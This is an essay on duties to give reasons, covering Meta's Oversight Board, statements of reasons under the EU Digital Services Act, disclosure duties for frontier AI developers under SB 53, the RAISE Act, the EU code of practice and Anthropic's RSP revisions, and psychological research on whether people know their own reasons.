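Meta must obey the board's decisions about particular posts, but not its wider policy recommendations. Meta's *Further asked questions* promises a public response to each recommendation within 30 days. By April 2025 the company was giving itself 60 days, according to a Reuters report in InnovationAus. Meta can therefore turn down a recommendation as long as it gives some reason.

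### The faked video of a Scottish councillor

In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic video that showed a Labour councillor in Scotland saying that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The video was apparently AI-generated, and the sound didn't quite match the movements of her face. She and another person reported it. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) says that no human at Meta reviewed the post, even after both of them appealed. The other person then took the case to the board.

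Meta gave a reason for leaving the video up only when the board asked. The company concluded that the video broke none of its rules and didn't need an AI label. In its view, the remark accused some refugees of rape, not refugees as a group. Under the *Chenery* rule, a court reviewing an agency would have ignored this reason, since nobody had relied on it when the video stayed online. The board considered it because its job is to decide what should happen to the post, as well as whether Meta reached its decision properly.

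A majority of the board thought the video accused refugees as a whole of serious crimes and ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech. If the video had not been hate speech, the majority would have left it up with a "High Risk AI" label. The majority found no breach of the bullying rules, which protect public figures less than private individuals.

The decision records three sets of objections. Some members thought that the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, not refugees, and that political speech deserved more protection. On misinformation, one minority preferred a milder label, while another would have removed the video because the harm was serious and Meta rarely applies AI labels. Stephen Sedley worried that a duty to give reasons would pressure a group to appear unanimous. The board avoids much of that pressure by publishing its disagreements without naming members.

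The board also recommended that Meta use "high risk" labels more widely, do more to slow the spread of deceptive AI content and increase penalties for accounts that keep sharing it. In *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, Constantin (2026) counts nine recommendations across this case and a second one, about a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner that the board also ordered Meta to remove.

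Meta's AI labels came out of an earlier exchange with the board. In February 2024 the board ruled on a misleadingly edited video of President Biden. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos of people saying things they hadn't said, so it allowed this one. The board agreed the video could stay, called the rule incoherent and recommended labelling such content instead of removing it. Two months later, Meta announced it would label a wider range of AI-made material and stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule.

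That reply was fairly specific, so outsiders could compare it with Meta's later behaviour. In the councillor's case, Meta decided that a realistic fake of a politician didn't need a label, though it seems an obvious candidate for one.

### How many recommendations Meta carries out

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and says that 74% of them "are implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". That figure combines three different outcomes. Work in progress may never be finished, and if Meta says it was already doing something, the recommendation may have changed nothing. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

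The count also depends on how Meta groups the recommendations. In the appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta says it tracks its work on similar recommendations from three cases under one of them. That case, about a post supporting the Kurdish militant leader Abdullah Öcalan, dates from 2021. The board evidently had to repeat itself, and Meta was still reporting progress more than four years later.

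Some of the board's decisions have led Meta to change the short explanations it sends to other users. Turner reports that Meta made its notices more specific for users whose posts it removes after a government complains that the posts break local law. She also says that notification rates rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram, though those figures don't measure how much information the notices contain.

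### Meta's changes of January 2025

Neither the board nor EU law made Meta justify its most important recent change to its content rules. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and that appear under a post. Meta would also relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and rely less on automated systems to find minor violations.

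Zuckerberg said in a video explaining the changes that the fact-checkers had been politically biased, that Meta's systems made too many mistakes, and that the recent elections felt like a cultural turning point towards free speech. Many people suspected that he wanted to please Trump, who had threatened him. Trump said "probably" when a reporter asked him whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats.

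That remark proves little, since Trump could only guess at Zuckerberg's motives and had reason to take credit. Zuckerberg had mentioned the elections himself, but as a change in public mood rather than a risk to his company. He may have meant everything he said and still have chosen that month because of Trump.

The way Meta made the changes is more suspicious. In decisions published that April, the board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily, departed from its usual procedure, and published nothing about any human rights assessment done beforehand. American courts treat an employer's departure from its own procedures as evidence of pretext, but one would also expect it from a chief executive who controls the company and is in a hurry.

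The board could only recommend that Meta assess the effects afterwards. Its co-chair Paolo Carozza told Reuters that he had "no reason to think that Meta is soured on the board", and Meta kept sending it cases. Later in 2025, after Meta had already replaced fact-checking in the United States, the board agreed to advise on extending Community Notes to other countries. The EU's rules leave a similar gap, because platforms must tell users about significant changes to their terms but don't have to give reasons for them.

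### Statements of reasons under the Digital Services Act

EU institutions have long had to give reasons for their acts, and the Digital Services Act of 2022 (DSA) puts a comparable duty on private companies. Article 17 requires a platform to send users a statement of reasons when it restricts their content for being illegal or breaking the platform's terms. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground and why it applies, and the ways to challenge the decision.

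A platform that names a ground it did not rely on seems to breach this duty, even if that ground would have justified the removal. As written, Article 17 therefore comes close to requiring the real reason. It is much less definite about how detailed the explanation must be. The standard is "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) criticise this standard because it has no benchmark, so platforms decide how specific to be.

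Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send their statements to a public database "without undue delay". The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened the database in September 2023. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) found that eight social media platforms submitted 353 million statements in the first 100 days, 23.8% of the total. This implies that all platforms together submitted nearly 1.5 billion.

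Each entry is a form with 35 fields. It omits the post itself for privacy reasons. In one field, the platform states whether the content was illegal or only against its terms. In another, it selects the type of violation from a list of 17 that includes scams, violence and animal welfare. Fourteen of the types are specific, and three are catch-alls.

### How specific the statements are

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal and colleagues, 2024) covers 131 million statements from November 2023. More than 99.8% cited the platform's own terms rather than a law. The ground for a decision and the category of content are separate fields, so a platform can rely on its terms and still report that a post was a scam. The figure is easy to misread as the share of statements that use a catch-all category, and Ranucci and colleagues treat it that way at one point.

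The figure does show that platforms almost always cite their own terms of service rather than the law. That reason will often be true, since most terms of service also prohibit illegal content. LinkedIn and Pinterest say they report content that breaks both the law and their rules as a breach of their rules. A user then gets an accurate reason but may not learn that the platform also thought the post was illegal. The database has a field for this, but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that only Snapchat used it systematically, marking 28.9% of its decisions based on its terms as also involving illegal content.

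Other work suggests that many entries contain little beyond the required minimum. Ranucci and colleagues cite two studies, the first by Groesch and others, who found that nearly half of the platforms they analysed gave no meaningful information except the mandatory category. In the second, Eßer and Spanakis tried to match each of 100 TikTok statements to a clause in TikTok's rules, and found that both the statements and the clauses often amounted to catch-alls.

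*Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms, against ten questions about what a record of a decision should preserve. A language model graded the answers and the author checked them. Only five statements said that the content broke the platform's terms but was not illegal. The sample is tiny, but the paper notes a limitation that also applies to the larger studies. The database contains what platforms submit to the Commission, and the message a user receives may be more specific because it can refer to the post. The database alone therefore cannot show how well platforms explain themselves to users.

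### Entries that conflict with other disclosures

Platforms must also publish regular transparency reports with totals for their moderation decisions. Since July 2025 they have had to use standard templates, which makes it easier to compare the reports with the database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for eight social media platforms, using all 630 million statements the platforms filed in the second half of 2025. The table shows how many decisions seven of the platforms reported taking on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

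| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

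Different labelling can't explain most of the larger gaps. Snapchat filed only about 2.4 million statements of any kind and LinkedIn about 0.2 million, so most of the decisions in their reports seem to be missing from the database. Most of X's also seem to be missing, because the other seven platforms account for almost all of the 630 million statements. The database and the reports also differ on what prompted decisions. Snapchat attributed about 1.76 million decisions in the database to complaints about illegal content but only 2,961 in its report, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

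The discrepancies about automation are harder to explain innocently. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but didn't mark any statement in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it made them almost instantly. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already pointed to earlier research on a platform that reported some automation elsewhere but none in the database.

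A person can't read and judge a post in an instant, so X's timestamps are strong evidence against its entries. The cause could be a badly configured form or a narrow definition of "automated" rather than an intent to deceive. The discrepancy matters to users either way, because someone who knows that software removed a post has a good argument for asking a human to look at it.

Some platforms also filed late. X submitted nothing on 52 days, and half of its statements arrived more than a month after the decision. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, while LinkedIn's was close to zero.

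### Enforcement

In July 2024, in a case brought by Danny Mekić, an Amsterdam court held that X had breached Article 17 by failing to explain properly why it had restricted the visibility of his account. A user can therefore get a court to rule that a reason was too vague, but few people will sue over a restricted account.

The Commission has focused on the steps before and after a platform gives its reasons. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). RTÉ reported that users appealing on Facebook and Instagram apparently could not add explanations or evidence.

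Meta offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20.

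These changes let users respond to Meta's reasons but don't require Meta to give better ones. According to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), the Commission said that closing this part of the case was not a finding that Meta followed all the rules on reporting content. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 complaints across Europe this year, wants Meta to say who will examine the evidence and how much of that work it will automate. If software also handles the appeal, no person might read the user's rebuttal.

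### Volume, format and audience

The eight platforms in Trujillo and colleagues' study filed about 3.4 million statements a day, too many for people to write individually. TikTok processed 91% of its statements without any human decision. Automated reasons can still be true. If software removes a post because it detects nudity, "nudity" is probably a more accurate account of the decision than a thoughtful paragraph someone writes later. Boilerplate at this scale mainly omits what ties the reason to the particular post, such as which image the software flagged.

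The Oversight Board could explain its reading of the councillor's video in detail because it chose the case and spent months on it. Its decision came ten months after the post, which had received just over 5,000 views. The decision will help Meta and the public understand the rule, but it came too late to spare the councillor much harm. The board's cases are a poor guide to Meta's ordinary decisions, because the board picks cases it finds important.

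A form can make reasons vague even when a platform wants to be clear. In the EU database, the catch-all category for breaches of a platform's terms has subcategories for adult material, age limits and prohibited goods, which overlap with the specific categories. Ranucci and colleagues point out that a platform may then have "two true descriptions with no rule of choice". To see how the categories fit platforms' rules, they had a language model sort 447 policy documents from 31 services. The catch-all received 21.4% of the model's assignments, more than any other category.

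That experiment is weak evidence, because when one of the researchers checked a sample of 75 passages, she agreed with only about 30% of the model's specific assignments. But the overlap between categories and their poor fit for some services are visible without the model. An encyclopedia and a marketplace have to use the same list as a pornography site. The researchers suggest adding a compulsory field for the kind of rule a user broke, which would distinguish a post that might hurt someone from a seller's missing paperwork.

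The intended reader also affects what a reason contains, and a text that suits one reader may be nearly useless to another. A user wants to know what was wrong with a post and how to get it back. Researchers and regulators want entries they can count and compare, preferably without personal data. The board writes for the public and for the Meta staff who will apply its reasoning to other posts.

One advantage of the database over the board's decisions is that outsiders can test its short reasons in bulk. X's claim that it didn't use automation would look plausible in a single statement, but is hard to believe across a long run of nearly instant decisions. Researchers could see this pattern only because the form required every platform to record when it acted and whether it used automation.

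Better reporting forms won't help much if nobody checks the entries. Under the new templates for transparency reports, platforms were supposed to report the accuracy of their automated systems by language, but three of the eight reported it by country and Pinterest gave no breakdown. YouTube published figures implying that its systems for videos and other user content caught about one violation in 670, which almost certainly reflects an error or an unusual definition.

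## Who already owes reasons in AI governance

By December 2026, AI developers owed more written explanations than most of the oversight bodies attached to them. California requires large developers to justify changes to their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them. OpenAI's safety committee has no similar duty to explain why it allowed or stopped a release. The table sorts the main duties by the four levels: no duty, some reason, an adequate reason and the real reason.

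| Who | Source of the duty | What they must explain | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers in California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Material changes to the safety framework | Some reason, and no materially false statements |
| Large developers in New York | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | The same |
| Developers that signed the EU code of practice | The code, which rests on the AI Act | Why a model's risks are acceptable and how they decided to proceed | Adequate reason, with part of the real one |
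| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company policy | Very little | None for most decisions |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Company policy and terms agreed with two attorneys general | Very little | None for most decisions |
| European Commission, including its AI Office | EU treaties | Every legal act | Adequate reason, plus a ban on hidden improper purposes |
| US agencies that work by voluntary agreement | Administrative Procedure Act, where it applies | Usually nothing | None until they take binding action |

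### California and New York

California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

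The statute sets no standard for how good the justification must be. It also doesn't define a material modification, as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer is the first to judge whether it owes an explanation. A company that wrote "we have updated this section to reflect current practice" could fairly argue that it had complied. The 30 days also give lawyers time to compose a reason after the change has been made, which the *Chenery* rule would not allow an agency to do.

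A stricter part of the same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. Suppose a developer drops a safeguard to save money and announces that the safeguard didn't work. If the safeguard did work, the announcement is false and probably unlawful. The case is harder if the safeguard had failed but the company cared only about the money. In *Virginia Bankshares*, the Supreme Court would not let shareholders sue over a false motive alone, and a California court might read SB 53 the same way.

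The ban exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so an executive who sincerely repeated a claim without checking it might get no protection, much as under the Sixth Circuit's version of the honest-belief defence. Developers may redact what they publish, for instance to protect trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

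Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* only the state's attorney general can sue for them. An outsider who suspects a pretext can complain to the attorney general but can't sue the developer under the statute.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out a version of the RAISE Act that repeats the justification duty almost word for word. Two differences could matter. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each listed subject, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider extra publication requirements. The office could presumably use that power to specify what a justification must contain.

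The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. They cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, and delayed enforcement until January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. So New York's duty does not yet bind anyone. To prepare, the state opened a registration portal for developers in November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027.

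Federal law has not displaced SB 53 so far. In mid-November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed it as current law and noted that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. California has since passed two laws on AI audits, but neither requires developers to be audited. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

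Much also depends on how California applies the existing text of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as one that lets companies design their own safeguards and lets government bodies check what the companies say about those safeguards. It lists how detailed a framework should be among the choices California still has to make. A vague framework weakens the duty to justify changes, because a company can change its practice a great deal without changing the document.

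### The EU's "reasons for proceeding"

The EU asks for much more. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to health, safety or society. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

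Each signatory must keep a changelog that describes "how and why" it updated its safety framework. It must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. In a section on its reasons for proceeding, the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' input affected the decision.

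The conditions are the cleverest part of this because a signatory writes down its commitment in advance, whereas Schauer has to infer a decision-maker's commitment from the reason given. If the company says that its model is safe because nobody outside can copy the weights, and somebody then copies them, the AI Office can ask what happens next without having to guess whether the company was sincere.

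The account of how the company decided comes closer to the real reason than anything in SB 53. A company could still offer a pretext by describing its review meetings accurately but omitting that the chief executive had already promised customers a launch date.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 but not these duties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It fines companies for breaking the Act, not the code, so a company that doesn't follow the code must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

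### Anthropic's February revision

Anthropic rewrote its best-known safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), about eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The policy dates from September 2023 and set capability levels for models and the safeguards that each level required. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, kept the safeguards already in place but dropped that commitment. It also turned some of Anthropic's obligations, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

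Anthropic (2026) explained the change at some length. It said its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because stronger models come out before such trials finish. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, citing a RAND report that calls the highest standard of model security "currently not possible". It added that it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

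The policy itself contains another reason, which Williams and Freund treat as the main one. If Anthropic slowed down and its rivals didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund also report that the company worried the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit when a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have such serious consequences.

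These are good reasons because they are specific, they include admissions of failure, and outsiders can check several of them. But the announcement is less clear about what these reasons explain. It never uses the word "pause", although Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, said its biggest change was the move away from implied commitments to pause. The announcement also mainly emphasizes safeguards that no single company can build, whereas the policy stresses the harm of falling behind. Those are different problems, because a company that can't build a safeguard could still wait until somebody can.

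Anthropic describes that cost as a loss to safety research, but the announcement doesn't mention that the company would also lose revenue. The omission doesn't prove pretext, because the two motives are compatible and the stated one is plausible. Version 3.0 also took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but the timing is weak evidence of pretext because the revision dealt with catastrophic risks, not the contract terms the Pentagon disputed.

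Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text of the RSP for smaller changes. The policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons or mentions cyber operations.

SB 53 may not have required any of this explanation. Anthropic wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its statutory duties, and says it also covers cyber, nuclear and radiological threats. If that document alone counts as the framework under SB 53, Anthropic can rewrite the RSP without owing California a justification. A developer could then make its bolder promises in a voluntary policy and put only those it is sure it can keep in the statutory one. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to both, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

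#### What critics made of it

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favourable. They point out that the old commitment always had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Many people had nevertheless taken the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company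 wouldn't keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

They also apply something close to Schauer's test. If no company can be careful alone without falling behind, Anthropic should be pressing hard for laws that bind everyone, and they thought it was doing less than its own reasoning required. The later evidence is mixed. In October a draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

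On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Halting general release is a smaller step than halting development, and the revised policy had left room for stronger measures if Anthropic had a clear lead, so the pause is less awkward than it may seem for a company that had said it couldn't stop alone. Amodei explained the pause in an essay. SB 53 did not require him to, because it requires a report when a developer deploys a model, not when it holds one back.

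Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February, most recently in July, and publishes a marked-up copy with each version (Anthropic, 2026). These copies show exactly what changed but not why. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

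### "Comply or explain" in company law

The new RSP works rather like a corporate governance code. Anthropic lists what the whole industry ought to do, and its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, must address any gaps between that list and its own practice. British listed companies have been subject to a similar rule, known as "comply or explain", since the Cadbury Report of 1992. A company may depart from the code, for example by letting one person serve as both chair and chief executive, as long as it tells its shareholders why.

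The explanations have often been poor. *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), by Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, followed 245 large British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code frequently explained why in standard wording. A 2009 study that RiskMetrics led for the European Commission found insufficient explanations for more than 60% of departures. Billions of entries in the EU's database of content decisions suggest that online platforms, too, often meet a duty to give reasons without explaining much.

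In separate work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code outperformed the others, including those that complied fully. Perhaps well-run companies write better explanations. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat every departure as a failure, and it suggests that investors could have learned something from reading the explanations.

In 2014 the European Commission recommended that a company departing from the code explain how and why it departed, how it made the decision internally, what it does instead and, if the departure is temporary, when it expects to comply. California or New York could borrow most of this to define a "justification". The part about internal decision-making would be the most useful against pretext, because it is easier to disprove a false account of a meeting than of a motive.

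The rule is weaker for AI developers than for listed companies, for two reasons. Listed companies follow a governance code that somebody else wrote, whereas Anthropic wrote both the recommendations and the explanations for not meeting them. Shareholders who dislike an explanation can also vote against the directors or sell their shares, while most people who read a Risk Report can do neither.

### Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Committee

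The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees own no shares and are independent of the company's managers and investors (Anthropic, 2026). Their power to choose directors could matter more than any safety framework, but a trustee who uses it has no general duty to tell the public why.

Version 3.0 of the RSP also gives the Trust a role when Anthropic decides to go ahead with a model partly because competitors' models are already so risky that its own adds little risk. In that case, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. A second approval makes sense because a convenient argument is most tempting in this decision. But the rule doesn't require reasons for the approval. The public gets the company's argument and learns that the trustees accepted it, but doesn't find out what they doubted or whether anything else persuaded them.

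The Trust does occasionally speak in public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trustees, and its foreword says that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". Delaware law only requires a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit, to report on that purpose to its stockholders every two years, but Anthropic plans to publish its report annually. A yearly commentary can describe the trustees' general outlook, but it is a poor substitute for reasons given when they decide something.

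Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public places a stricter duty on the company, though not on the Trust. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Investors can sue over material falsehoods in such a document, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Omnicare* (2015) that this includes stating an opinion the speaker doesn't hold.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, formed in 2024 and chaired by Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, can delay a release until the company deals with its concerns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened it in October 2025, when they agreed not to oppose a restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. Under the terms they negotiated, the Committee belongs to the nonprofit and can order safety measures, up to halting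 a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. The attorneys general also receive advance notice of major changes in governance.

These terms settle what the Committee may do and who sits on it, but they don't require it to publish reasons. Meta's Oversight Board has to explain itself even when it rules on a single post. The Committee can stop a release that the thresholds allow, which is valuable because no framework can foresee everything, but it then can't point to a threshold as its explanation. If it halted a model and said only that it had "safety concerns", employees and investors would know about as much as they did when the old board called Altman "not consistently candid". The attorneys general could find out more, since they supervise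 charities and can demand documents.

### The Commission, and people affected by AI decisions

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the Commission's ordinary duties apply to it. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union says that legal acts "shall state the reasons on which they are based". The EU's courts require reasoning clear enough for the people affected to understand the decision and for a judge to review it, but they don't require an answer to every point. Like American courts under *Chenery*, they generally won't let an institution supply missing reasons for the first time in court.

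A false reason can satisfy the duty to state reasons under Article 296. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the Court of Justice separated that duty from the question of whether the reasons are correct. The Commission could therefore fine a developer in a clear decision that concealed why it really acted, and Article 296 alone would not be enough to challenge it.

A separate rule, Article 263 of the same treaty, lets the EU courts annul an act for misuse of powers, which covers an act whose "exclusive or main purpose" was something other than the stated one. In *Giuffrida v Council* (1976), the Council had held an internal competition for a senior post to promote one particular official who was already doing the work. An unsuccessful candidate sued, and the court annulled the appointment. Such findings are rare because the challenger needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence of the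 hidden purpose, which in this case the Council had more or less admitted.

The rule is wider than the census ruling in one respect, because an EU institution can lose even if its stated purpose did play a minor part in the decision. But an improper purpose does not invalidate the act if it was only secondary. If the Commission opened a case against an American developer mainly to reduce risk and partly to help European competitors, the developer would probably lose this argument.

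All of this applies only to acts with binding legal effects, such as a fine or a formal order. It generally doesn't apply when the AI Office privately persuades a company to delay a model, or quietly decides to take no action. Since the code of practice relies on regular exchanges between the Office and signatories, much of the supervision may fall outside Article 296.

The AI Act also gives some individuals a right to reasons from whoever uses an AI system, though not from the system's overseer. If a bank or employer turns someone down on the basis of certain high-risk systems, Article 86 lets that person demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules on those systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed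 rules to identify high-risk systems, so it seems likely to have little effect before then.

Data protection law already requires some explanations of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. That is a duty to give the real reason, and it is easier to impose on software than on a committee because it requires no inquiry into private motives.

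### Voluntary agreements in Washington

The US government oversees frontier AI mostly through agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, tests models before release with their permission. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in 2024 with the center's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

Courts can review little of this work because the Administrative Procedure Act usually limits them to final agency action. The Supreme Court said in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that such action must complete the agency's decision-making and have legal consequences. If the Center's testers tell a developer that a model worries them and the developer delays its release, the developer has made the decision. The testers owe no reasons to the public or to a rival developer that suspects they judged its model more harshly.

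The White House accord of 29 September 2026 extends this approach. President Trump and six companies agreed on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January.

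A court would have trouble reviewing the accord. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. Constitutional claims are still possible, and Anthropic brought one against Trump's order to stop using its technology. The companies' promises may have more legal force than the government's side of the deal, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception.

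If an agency punished a company for leaving the accord or failing an audit, for instance by excluding it from federal contracts, that would normally be final action. The agency would then have to explain itself, and a court could compare its explanation with the record. An official who got what he wanted just by hinting at exclusion would probably never have to explain anything.

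## Experiments on whether stated reasons are true and whether giving them helps

A duty to give the real reason for a decision only makes sense if decision-makers know what that reason was. Psychologists have tested whether they do since the 1970s, usually by changing something that affects people's choices and then asking them to explain those choices. Other researchers have tested whether people decide differently when they have to explain themselves. The two questions are separate, because having to explain a decision can make someone decide more carefully even if the explanation they give is false.

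### What people know about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked passers-by in shops which of several garments was the best quality. Fifty-two people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Another 378 people, who compared four different nightgowns, showed a similar preference for those on the right.

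Another of their experiments is closer to how a manager judges an employee. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. Most of those who saw the cold version found his looks, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were much the same in both versions. They said these features had made them dislike him, but they found the features irritating because they disliked him.

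Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by picking a cause that sounds plausible, much as a stranger would, rather than by looking inward at how they made it. In one test, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. The researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut made no difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. On this theory, people are often right about their reasons, but only when the true cause is noticeable and plausible.

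Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Critics replied that the paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the experiments used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one experiment found clear evidence that people knew what had influenced them. In 1984, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports, especially when people say what they are thinking while they work on a task. So it is doubtful that people have no access to their own reasoning, but there is better support for the narrower claim that they can be sincerely and confidently wrong about it.

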